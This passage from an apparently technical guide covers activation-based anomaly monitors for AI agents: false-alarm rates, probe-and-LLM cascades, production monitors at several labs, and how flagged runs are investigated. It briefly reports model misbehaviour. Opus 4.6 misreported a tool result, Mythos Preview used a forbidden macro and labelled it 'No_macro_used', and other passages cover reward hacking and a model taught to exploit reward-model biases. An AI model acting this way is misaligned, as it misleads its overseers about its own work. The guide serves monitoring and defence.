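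| Refunds without checking the order | An added line in the system prompt | A harmless added line of the same length |
| Skipping the identity check when a customer mentions a holiday | A fine-tuned copy of the agent | The same conversations with a copy fine-tuned on similar data without the fault |
| A fault known only to a colleague outside the team | The colleague plants it | The colleague prepares the controls |

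The team fits a separate baseline to normal runs of each fine-tuned copy. It chooses the layer, score and threshold before the colleague reveals the last fault. For each fault, it reports the share of runs caught at the threshold meant to flag 1% of normal runs, and the share that the number of steps would catch if it also flagged 1% of normal runs. It also reports how many of the matched controls the monitor flags. If the monitor flags nearly as many controls as faulty runs, it has mostly detected the unusual prompt.

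The team needs enough runs of each fault to measure the share that the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 60% of 200 faulty runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 53% to 67%. With 50 runs, it widens to about 46% to 74%. The team should not average the results across the four faults, because the average would depend on how many runs of each it included. If the monitor catches 80% of the planted faults but only 20% of the failures from the archive, the retailer should expect the monitor to miss most failures of the kind the retailer already has.

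## False alarms in a deployed system

A monitor that does well in tests can still produce mostly false alarms in live traffic, where faulty runs are much rarer. Before switching it on, a team needs to estimate how many of its alarms will be false and decide what an alarm should trigger.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a monitor scores N runs with a base rate of b. It raises TPR × bN true alarms and FPR × (1 − b)N false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

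precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

If a company runs a model a million times a day and 100 of those runs are anomalous, a monitor with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 1% would catch 60 of the 100 and flag 9,999 of the 999,900 normal runs. Its precision would be 60/10,059, or about 0.6%. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the company would need about 105 people working eight-hour days to review them all.

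The same relation is simpler in terms of odds:

odds that a flagged run is anomalous = b/(1 − b) × TPR/FPR

Suppose 1 in 10,000 runs is anomalous, and a monitor flags 60% of anomalous runs and 1% of normal ones. An alarm is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds that a run is anomalous by 60, but those odds start at 1 to 9,999, so the flagged run is still probably normal. Only 0.6% of flagged runs would be anomalous, and catching every anomalous run would raise that precision only to 1%. If the monitor still caught 60% of anomalous runs, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 5.7%, and reaching 50% would require a false positive rate of 0.006%. Setting a conformal threshold that strict requires at least about 16,700 calibration runs.

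A stricter threshold catches fewer faults, sometimes far fewer. One of the trained probes that Gao tested on an agent had an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set to allow at most 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out an attacker's instructions.

### Adding a second check

The company can send the first monitor's alarms to a slower and more accurate check, such as a language model that reads the whole run, instead of making the monitor stricter. Suppose this check keeps 90% of the true alarms and rejects 99% of the false ones. That leaves 54 of the 60 true alarms and about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so precision rises to 54/154, or about 35%. The second check multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by a further 90, but the system misses six more faults.

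The calculation assumes that the errors of the two stages are independent. The second check must reject 99% of the normal runs that the first monitor flagged, but these runs are unusual. They may be in a rare language or on an alarming subject, which could mislead the second check too. If it rejected only 90% of them, about 1,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be 5%. The company should measure the second check's error rate on flagged runs, because the rate on ordinary traffic may be much lower.

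The second check is likely to make different mistakes if it uses different evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe trained on Claude's activations with two separate language models that read the text. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the larger text model's scores than the two text models' scores did with each other. This suggests that a probe and a text model miss different attacks. It is weaker evidence about whether they raise false alarms on the same harmless requests, which is what matters for precision.

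### What an alarm triggers

The tolerable FPR depends on the cost of a false alarm compared with the cost of a miss. Let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, meaning the loss that the response to an alarm would have prevented. Alarms save more than they cost as long as

TPR × b × M > FPR × (1 − b) × A

so the highest FPR worth tolerating is

FPR_max = TPR × b/(1 − b) × M/A

The table applies this to the company with a million runs a day, again with a TPR of 60%. The costs are invented. A miss costs more in the lower rows because stopping a run or a user prevents more harm than responding later.

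| Response to an alarm | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Lowest precision worth having | Highest FPR worth tolerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the run | $0.0001 | $5 | 0.002% | No limit |
| Call a second model | $0.05 | $250 | 0.02% | 30% |
| Rank the run for human review | $5 | $250 | 2% | 0.3% |
| Pause the run | $25 | $500 | 4.8% | 0.12% |
| Block the user | $500 | $1,000 | 33% | 0.012% |

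With an FPR of 1%, the first monitor is good enough to decide which runs to log or send to a second model, but not which runs people should read. A precision of 35% after the second check would justify pausing a run and barely justify blocking a user. These limits are generous because a monitor with the highest tolerable FPR has no net benefit. The best threshold is stricter and flags only runs that are each suspicious enough to justify the response.

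Ranking runs by anomaly score does not need a fixed threshold. If reviewers can read 200 runs a day, they read the 200 with the highest scores, and the false positive rate cannot exceed 0.02%.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for the second row in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. When a low-compute probe only decides which conversations a larger model reads, its false positives use extra computation but do not disturb users. They found that a probe combined with a text model performed better than either alone, even when the text model was the weaker of the two.

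The response to an alarm also determines how the monitor must run. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library with two modes. An inline probe can stop a request before the model produces its next token, but the model has to wait for the probe. An asynchronous probe adds no delay, which suits logging and review.

An inline probe also needs a rule for checks that time out. It can fail open and let the request continue, or fail closed and stop it. Failing closed adds false alarms that would not show up in a calibration set. If 0.1% of checks timed out, the company would stop about 1,000 runs a day for that reason alone, ten times the number of anomalous runs.

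### Google DeepMind's Gemini probes

The best-documented production case is Kramár and colleagues' work on cyberattack probes at Google DeepMind. Their findings, published in January 2026, informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. These are trained probes, not baselines, so their error rates don't show how well a baseline would perform. But both kinds of monitor must detect rare faults in very varied normal traffic.

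Long prompts caused the highest false alarm rates. One design flagged 82% of very long harmless prompts, and two others flagged 44% and 14%. Some designs missed attacks instead. A standard attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all tokens, flagged none of the long harmless prompts but missed 88% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A low false positive rate on long inputs can therefore mean that the monitor rarely flags anything, including attacks.

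Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe, which then flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones and missed 1.3% of the attacks, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The researchers selected a design that uses the highest average over a short window of tokens, and it did nearly as well after training on short prompts only. It flagged about 10 of 812 harmless long test prompts (1.2%), so its true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

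The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that the researchers prompted to judge the same requests.

| Test prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts, flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks, missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
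| Attacks over several turns, missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by minimising a weighted sum of error rates. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. One percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

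Google's weights apply to rates, not single events, so weighting the false positive rate (FPR) ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks doesn't mean that Google considers one false alarm worse than one missed attack. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a percentage point of FPR covers 9,999 times as many prompts as a percentage point of missed attacks, so the weights make one miss count about 1,000 times as much as one false alarm. If one prompt in 100 were an attack, the same weights would make a miss count only about ten times as much.

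Because harmless security questions have a low weight, many of the false alarms fall on a small group of users. If errors were independent, a security engineer who asks 20 such questions a day, each with a 6.7% chance of a false alarm, would have a 75% chance of at least one that day. A single alarm from such a probe is therefore a poor reason to block a user.

The researchers then combined the probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

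- If the probe's score is below t₀, the prompt passes.
- If the score is above t₁, the system flags the prompt without a second opinion.
- If the score is in between, the language model decides.

The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. Its weighted error on the test data was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash. A cascade that used the probe and sent some prompts to Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, and sending 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone. Sending more prompts to Flash eventually raised the error again, presumably because the probe's most confident decisions are more reliable than Flash's. The advantage over Flash is uncertain because Kramár and colleagues plotted the cascades by trying thresholds on the test data, and most of the confidence intervals overlap.

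The share of the probe's false alarms that Flash can reject also depends on whether the two make errors independently. Flash flags only 0.3% of ordinary short prompts, so it would reject 99.7% of the probe's false alarms on such prompts if their errors were independent. But many of the probe's false alarms are likely to be harmless security questions, and Flash flags 14.1% of these. If all the false alarms were harmless security questions, and Flash flagged them at that same rate, it would reject only about 86%.

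A baseline could use the lower threshold in the same way, but using the upper one would be risky. A very high probe score means that a prompt strongly resembles known attacks, whereas a very high anomaly score means only that a run is very unusual, as the harmless Swahili conversations in the guard-model experiment were. Every alarm from a baseline should therefore go to the second check. That check is also harder than it is after an alarm from a cyberattack probe, because a baseline's alarm doesn't indicate what the language model should look for.

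### Monitors at Anthropic, Reflection AI and OpenAI

Anthropic has published figures from a system that looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A trained probe reads Claude's activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, and the final score is a weighted sum of their scores. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

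These rates amount to 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals per million exchanges, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it. The 0.05% flag rate presumably includes some real attacks, so the false positive rate can hardly be higher. The flag rate also limits precision. If 100 exchanges in a million were attacks and the system caught every one, 400 of the 500 refusals would still be false.

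Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first such system in 2025. When they measured four designs themselves, they found a smaller change.

| System | Refusals on production traffic | Computing cost (older design = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on input and output | 0.073% | 100 |
| One language model that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150 |
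| Small language model, then a larger one | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a language model | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Two of the designs without a probe refused less traffic, so the probe's clearest benefit is the computation it saves. In the cascade of two language models, the first stage had to read everything and accounted for about 77% of the computation. Using a probe for that stage requires almost no extra computation because it reuses activations that Claude has already computed. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the probe system, compared with five in 569,000 on the cascade, but with so few vulnerabilities, that difference could easily be chance.

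At Reflection AI, Alfano and colleagues trained a cyberattack probe on more than a million labelled passages and tested it on runs from deployment and other sources. With the threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless runs, it caught 72.7% of the harmful deployment runs and flagged 1.32% of the harmless ones. With the 5% threshold, it caught 92.5% and flagged 6.93%. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a run is harmful by 55 at the stricter threshold and by 13 at the looser one. If one run in 10,000 were harmful, only about 0.5% of flagged runs would be harmful at the stricter threshold and 0.1% at the looser one, so flagged runs would need a second check before anyone blocked a user.

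Some of those apparent false alarms may have been correct. In runs that contained harm somewhere, the looser setting flagged 21% of the passages labelled harmless, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless runs. When the researchers read the flagged passages from the harmful runs, many appeared to be harmful and mislabelled by the language model. They left the labels unchanged. Labelling errors like these can make a monitor's false-positive rate look higher than it is, and they matter more as the real rate gets smaller.

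OpenAI monitors its own staff's use of its models for signs that an agent is misbehaving. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a cascade that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for one kind of misbehaviour, reward hacking, in which an agent earns its score by cheating instead of doing the task. It describes them in *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026).

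### Alarm fatigue in intensive care

Hospitals are one example of a workplace where people have to answer low-precision alarms all day. Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a limit. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a 12-day count at the Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, averaging 350 alerts per bed per day, and 771 in one intensive care unit. It also cites a week-long count of 2,176 alarms in a children's unit, of which 68% were false, 26% came from staff handling the patient or equipment, and 5.5% led to a change in treatment.

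If only the last group counts as true alarms, precision was 5.5%, about nine times the first monitor's in the million-run example. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports estimates of 86% to 99.5% for the share of alarms that are false, and says nurses respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day. Responding takes up 35% of a nurse's working time, according to *Determining Factors of Alarm Fatigue among Nurses in Intensive Care Units*.

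Alarm fatigue is sensory overload from too many alarms, and it can lead staff to ignore alarms or switch them off. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a survey of more than 1,300 hospital workers in which 78% agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately. The survey recorded opinions about colleagues' behaviour rather than measuring it. Ignoring or disabling alarms can be fatal. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* cites 98 alarm-related incidents recorded by a US hospital accreditor between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal.

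In the same survey, 69% of respondents said newer equipment did not solve the problem. Widening the limits until the alarms stop is also dangerous, and *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* lists unsafe limits among the results of alarm fatigue. Looking for specific causes is safer. Many false alarms come from patients moving or from electrodes with poor skin contact, and reattaching an electrode stops its false alarms without making the monitor less sensitive to real ones.

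AI teams can treat false alarms in the same way. Their own test runs and system prompt changes are like staff handling the equipment, so teams can label these runs and keep them out of the review queue. If many alarms come from one harmless type of run, teams can add checked examples of it to the reference set, as in the Swahili experiment. They can also group similar alarms and have a reviewer judge a few from each group before deciding how to handle the rest.

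Unlike nurses responding to patient alarms, reviewers of AI runs can leave most alarms in a ranked queue. But a reviewer who reads 167 harmless runs for every faulty one may still stop paying attention. To check for this, a team can slip a few known failures into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

### Measuring false alarms after launch

Once the monitor is running, the team can estimate its precision by labelling a random sample of alarms. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) stored the complete monitor signals of 461 intensive-care patients. Nurse scientists labelled 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms under a written protocol, with 95% agreement between raters.

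When faults are rare, even a few labeling errors can distort measured precision. If reviewers mistook 1% of the 9,999 false alarms for real faults, they would add about 100 mislabeled runs to the 60 real faults, and measured precision would be 1.6% instead of 0.6%. A second reviewer should therefore check every run that the first calls faulty.

Misses are harder to count. The monitor in the example misses 40 faults a day among about 990,000 unflagged runs, so someone who read 1,000 of those runs at random would most likely find no faults. The team has to estimate the TPR from planted faults and user complaints.

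The retailer's agent is an easier case because ordinary failures are more common. Suppose 500 of its 100,000 monthly conversations are faulty, and the monitor flags 20% of these and 1% of the normal ones. That gives 100 true alarms and 995 false ones, which would take reviewers about 91 hours a month at five minutes each. If a second model keeps 80 of the true alarms and rejects 80% of the false ones, 279 alarms remain, of which 29% are real failures. Reviewers can read these in about 23 hours. They never see the other 420 failures, because the monitor missed 400 and the second model rejected 20.

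## Investigating a flagged state

After a monitor flags a run, someone has to find out why it is unusual. Skipping that step can lead to what EEG readers call over-reading, which means treating a harmless pattern as a sign of disease.

### Harmless patterns that look like epilepsy

Between seizures, the brains of people with epilepsy often produce brief spikes or sharp waves, known as epileptiform discharges. Healthy brains can produce similar shapes. *Overcoming traps and pitfalls leading to misinterpretation of normal EEG variants* (Gélisse, Benbadis and colleagues, 2024) describes about a dozen of these normal variants. EEG readers probably misinterpret the wicket spike most often. It is a sharp arch over the temporal lobe that usually comes in bursts during drowsiness or sleep, but a single one can look like an epileptic discharge. Studies have found wicket spikes in 0.04% to 15% of patients,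 and the highest figure comes from recordings that lasted one to eight days.

Some healthy people also have discharges that meet the usual description of epileptiform activity. Seneviratne, Cook and D'Souza (2017), in *Electroencephalography in the Diagnosis of Genetic Generalized Epilepsy Syndromes*, put the rate at 0.5% in healthy adults. *Presence of interictal epileptiform EEG discharges implies increased risk of recurrence* cites a study that found them in 4.7% of healthy people over 50. That study recorded for 24 hours, so age and recording time may both have raised the figure.

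Seneviratne and colleagues report that misdiagnosis rates for epilepsy reach 20% to 30% in general practice and outpatient clinics. In a systematic review of 27 studies, Anderson, Nguyen and colleagues found false diagnoses at rates from 2% to 71%. EEGs are only part of the cause, since typically a person faints, a doctor suspects a seizure, and the EEG then happens to show a sharp waveform. *Computer-assisted analysis of routine EEG to identify hidden biomarkers of epilepsy* (Lemoine, Neves Briard and colleagues, 2023) lists consequences that often last several years, including side effects from unnecessary drugs, restrictions on work, and stigma.

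### Criteria for calling an EEG abnormal

To reduce over-reading, the International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology proposed six criteria for an epileptiform discharge, which McLaren, Jing and colleagues (2022) list in *Journal Club*:

- The wave has two or three phases and a pointed peak.
- It is shorter or longer than the background waves.
- It rises and falls at different speeds.
- A slow wave follows it.
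- It disrupts the background activity.
- The pattern of voltages across the scalp suggests a source in the brain.

Kural, Duez and colleagues (2020), in *Criteria for defining interictal epileptiform discharges in EEG*, tested six criteria on 100 patients. Video recordings of the patients' attacks had established who had epilepsy. When the test required five of the six criteria, sensitivity (the share of patients with epilepsy whom it flagged) was 81.48% and specificity (the share without epilepsy whom it cleared) was 95.65%. Those percentages fit 44 of 54 patients with epilepsy and 44 of 46 without. The false-positive rate of about 4% is therefore based on two patients, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 15%.

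Experts who used no criteria did about as well, with an accuracy of 92% against 88%. *Utility of Operational Criteria for Identifying Interictal Epileptiform Discharges on EEG* (Yuan, Katyal and colleagues) also found no benefit for experts. Nine of them judged 200 possible discharges with an AUROC of 0.81 without the criteria and 0.82 with them, and the criteria did not make them agree with one another more often. *The operational definition of epileptiform discharges significantly improves diagnostic accuracy* (Kural and colleagues, 2023) found that trainees did improve. The result for trainees may be more relevant to AI teams, since hardly anyone has years of practice reading flagged activations.

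Criteria can also perform worse in everyday use than in the study that introduced them. The Salzburg criteria use EEG to identify prolonged seizures without convulsions. An earlier study found a specificity of 90%, but Ulvin, Nilsen and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity and specificity of the Salzburg EEG criteria for nonconvulsive status epilepticus*, measured 77% in 469 hospital patients. The criteria caught 50 of the 53 real cases but also flagged 95 other patients, so only 34% of the flagged patients had the condition. One of the false alarms was a woman with a malformed patch of cortex, whose baseline EEG showed that the flagged pattern was normal for her.

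There is no established equivalent for AI models. The six steps below are a proposal that combines these clinical habits with methods from published investigations. The cheapest checks come first because human review is expensive.

### Step 1: rule out recording faults and odd formatting

The reviewer checks that the monitor read the intended model version, layer and token, then looks for missing instructions, broken characters and stray formatting markers. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes sparse-autoencoder features whose activation on the start-of-text marker can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary words. If a software update caused the monitor to record that marker instead of the intended token, every run might look anomalous.

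Unusual spelling could also raise an anomaly score. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes a neuron that responds to fragments of words but not to complete content words, and fires strongly on 11.3% of tokens. Typing errors and product codes break into many fragments, so they could activate neurons like this one unusually often.

### Step 2: rerun the input and close variants

Replaying exactly the same text should produce practically the same activations, so a score that disappears on replay suggests a recording fault. The model's behaviour is less repeatable, because models usually choose their words partly at random and an agent's tools may return something new. One normal rerun therefore doesn't rule out a problem in the flagged run. Similarly, one normal EEG doesn't rule out epilepsy. *Epilepsy Diagnosis When the Routine Ancillary Tests Are Normal* (Mesraoua, Abou-Khalil and colleagues,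 2025) cites a study of 429 people with epilepsy in which the first recording caught discharges in 50%, rising to 84% by the third recording and 92% by the fourth.

Next, the reviewer changes one detail of the prompt at a time. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) traced an odd score, based on word probabilities, to a prompt that used "police" where the model gave high probability to "customs" or "security". If replacing such a word with a harmless alternative removes the anomaly, the wording probably caused it.

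A substitution can also rule out an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt mentioned vodka and got a Russian answer. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the word "vodka" was not the whole cause.

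### Step 3: compare with matched normal runs

The reviewer then scores normal runs that match the flagged one in task, language, length and tools. If they score just as high, the reference set probably lacks runs of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such a case when they looked for signs that Claude privately suspected it was being tested. Their method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations, so the user had brought up the idea of testing.

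### Step 4: find the layers, tokens and features

Many anomaly scores split into parts that show where the deviation lies. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over the principal components of the normal runs:

D² = Σⱼ (uⱼ · (x − μ))² / λⱼ

Here uⱼ is the j-th component, λⱼ is the variance of normal runs along it, and each term is that component's contribution. For the state (1.5, −1.5) in the earlier two-unit example, the whole distance comes from the difference between the units. The reviewer can repeat the calculation for each recorded layer and token. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a working server that checks whether a model is answering from memory instead of from the documents it received. For each request, the server returns an anomaly score and a list of the layers that exceed a limit.

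When an investigator tests dozens of layers, a few will stand out by chance. *In Machina N400* (2025), which studies where a small model registers an absurd last word in a sentence, accounts for this by looking for groups of neighbouring layers that deviate together. It compares these groups with those that appear when the signs of the differences are flipped at random 1,000 times.

A large deviation is not necessarily the cause of a problem. In agent runs, the most deviant step was often not the one where the run went wrong. Activation patching gives stronger evidence of cause. The reviewer copies activations from the flagged run into a matched normal run, one component at a time, and checks which ones reproduce the odd behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used patching to study how a model notices that researchers have inserted a concept into its activations. Only one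 component, the feed-forward step in layer 45, significantly raised detection when the researchers copied its activations into an undisturbed run.

Sparse autoencoders can help name what patching has located. *HalluSAE* (2026) first picks the layers most prone to hallucination, then ranks 131,072 features by their direct effect on the output and keeps the top 100. The paper calls these features responsible for the errors, but such a ranking is weaker evidence than an intervention. The feature labels also need checking. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* found features that were active on more than 90% of tokens, so they are unlikely to represent any particular subject. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a blind test in which a language model sees the evidence for one feature and has to pick its description out of ten.

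In a demanding test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that its trainers had secretly taught to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agents find this root cause. The autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, one of the biases, but none for the idea that connected the biases.

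### Tools that describe activations in words

Researchers have also trained language models to read activations and describe them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. They insert each activation vector v at a placeholder word in the oracle's own residual stream, where the existing vector is h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

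The oracle then answers a question such as "Is this statement true?" It was trained on about a million examples with known answers. In one test, models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads a model's internals. In another test, it recovered hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool of that kind.

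Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders describe activations without being asked questions. One copy of the model turns an activation vector into a short text, and a second copy turns the text back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. In the language-switching case, the texts mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared. That led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found prompts that had been translated into English while the answers were left in the original language. In the reward-model audit, agents with this tool found the root cause more often than agents without it, even when both could search all of the model's training data. The one exception was when agents could search only the pretraining text, which contained the documents that had introduced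 the idea, so searching was enough without the tool.

But much of what these tools write is false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that the Opus 4.6 autoencoder was right in 64% of its claims about a text's theme, 28% of those about people or things in it, and 24% of those about details. The same paper describes an autoencoder for a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose training started from deliberately false descriptions. It rebuilt the activations almost as well as a normally trained one (68% of their variance against 70%), although 99.3% of its claims were wrong, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) adds that such tools may draw on their own knowledge instead of the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question shifted their oracles'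 scores by up to 10%.

Flagged states may be especially hard to describe because both tools were trained mostly on ordinary activations. Both also rescale every vector to a standard length, so neither can explain an alarm caused by length alone. An autoencoder that captures 60% to 80% of the variance can lose directions in which normal runs barely vary, since preserving them hardly improves its training score, and Min and colleagues found their most telling anomalies in those directions. A description is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. It deserves more weight if the same theme recurs over several tokens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found to be a sign of accuracy, and if a changed prompt or a patching experiment supports it.

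### Step 5: read the output and the actions

A colleague who has not seen the explanation should read everything the model wrote and did, not just its final answer, since a vivid explanation could bias their reading. In one of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Anyone checking only the answer would have passed the run, even though the model had misreported what the tool returned. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was instructed not to use macros, but its script showed that it had used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true.

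### Step 6: decide and record

The reviewer classifies the run as a recording fault, a harmless variant, a real fault or unexplained. The last category matters because counting doubtful cases with clear ones can sharply lower precision. When Ulvin and colleagues counted only "certain" seizures, precision was 72% and sensitivity 77%. Adding the "possible" ones raised sensitivity to 94% but cut precision to 34%. The reviewer can hold unexplained runs until similar ones appear. EEG readers likewise accept weaker examples when there are more of them. *Spike count and morphology in the classification of epileptiform discharges* proposes accepting one very typical discharge, two moderately typical ones or seven indistinct ones.

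The record of an investigation should include the input, the activations, the model and baseline versions, each test and its result, and the reason for the decision. A later reviewer can then check the original evidence if the decision looks wrong.

### A catalogue of harmless variants

A team could also keep a catalogue of harmless variants, as EEG readers do, though no one appears to have published one for a language model. The most useful part of Gélisse and colleagues' guide is its tests for recognizing harmless EEG variants. For example, most normal variants have no slow wave after the spike and look the same each time they recur. Variants of the alpha rhythm disappear when the patient opens their eyes. An AI catalogue would also need a test for each entry, because a team that relied on resemblance alone could dismiss a real fault.

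Here is an invented entry for the retailer's customer-service agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Pasted tracking code |
| Appearance | High scores in early layers, only on the tokens of the code |
| Setting | A customer pastes a long code, which the model reads as many short fragments |
| Frequency | 120 of last month's 995 false alarms |
| Test | Replace the code with the short order number for the same parcel. The score returns to normal and the agent takes the same actions |
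| Dangerous lookalike | An attack suffix, which can also consist of odd fragments |
| How to tell them apart | The code matches a parcel in the database. Replacing an attack suffix makes the agent refuse a request it had accepted |
| Response | Move the run down the review queue, but keep the alarm |
| Valid for | The model and baseline versions on which the team ran the test |

The entry lowers a run's priority but leaves the alarm on, because an attacker could put a real tracking code next to a malicious instruction. Context can also change what a pattern means. Gélisse and colleagues note that EEG readers often treat one variant, the 6-Hz spike-and-wave, as a marker of epilepsy if they already suspect a genetic form of the disease, but as harmless if the patient has only fainted. Similarly, the retailer might accept a tracking code in a delivery query but investigate one in a request to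 change an account's password.

Before relying on an entry, the team can have two reviewers apply it separately to the same 50 runs, including some planted attacks. If the reviewers often disagree, or if either labels an attack harmless, the entry needs a more precise test.

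## Keeping the baseline valid when the model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the same prompt produces different activations afterwards. A baseline fitted before the update still describes the old model. Normal runs may now lie further from it and cause false alarms, or faulty runs may lie closer to it and go undetected. A high anomaly score on a single run could mean either that the run is unusual or that fine-tuning has shifted the model's activations in general.

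### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Suppose a team has whitened its activations, meaning that it has rotated and rescaled them so that normal runs vary independently in each of 100 dimensions, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then a plain sum of squares:

D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₀₀²

If the values are bell-shaped, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with 100 degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 14.1. The team sets its threshold at 135.8, which 1% of normal runs would then exceed.

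Now suppose that an update moves the mean by 0.45 standard deviations in every dimension. The average of each squared term rises from 1 to 1 + 0.45², or 1.2025, so the average D² rises to 120.25. The distribution is now a noncentral chi-squared, with a slightly larger spread:

variance of D² = 2 × (100 + 2 × 100 × 0.45²) = 281

The standard deviation is about 16.8. The threshold was 2.5 standard deviations above the average score but is now only 0.93 standard deviations above it, so about 17% of normal runs exceed the threshold. For the retailer with 100,000 conversations a month, false alarms would rise from 995 to about 17,300 a month. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take more than 1,400 hours.

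A shift of 0.45 would be hard to notice in any one dimension, but it makes the baseline much less reliable because the distance adds up the shifts in all dimensions.

| Whitened dimensions | Normal runs flagged after a shift of 0.45 in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 100 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

Only the total squared shift matters, so moving 4.5 standard deviations along a single direction also gives 17%. Small shifts therefore have a large effect in directions where normal runs hardly vary. If the standard deviation along one of these directions is 0.01, an update that moves the activations by 0.045 along it is enough to give the same 17%.

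Changes in spread also affect how many runs the monitor flags. If every standard deviation grows by 10% and the means stay the same, the monitor flags about 19% of normal runs. If every standard deviation shrinks by 10%, it flags almost none, but it may also miss more faulty runs, because they may have moved closer to the centre too.

### Probes after routine updates

Nobody appears to have measured these effects on a mean-and-covariance baseline for a language model, so the closest evidence comes from trained probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, then updated the models and left the probes unchanged. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that sound unsafe.

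Some of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. Others used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Engineers can keep the added weights separate or merge them into the model. QLoRA applies the same training to a quantized model. Duan tested each probe at six layers with five samples of training data, for 2,520 test cells in total. A loss counts as large if the probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05, and a probe counts as unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

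| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large loss | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, all kinds | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

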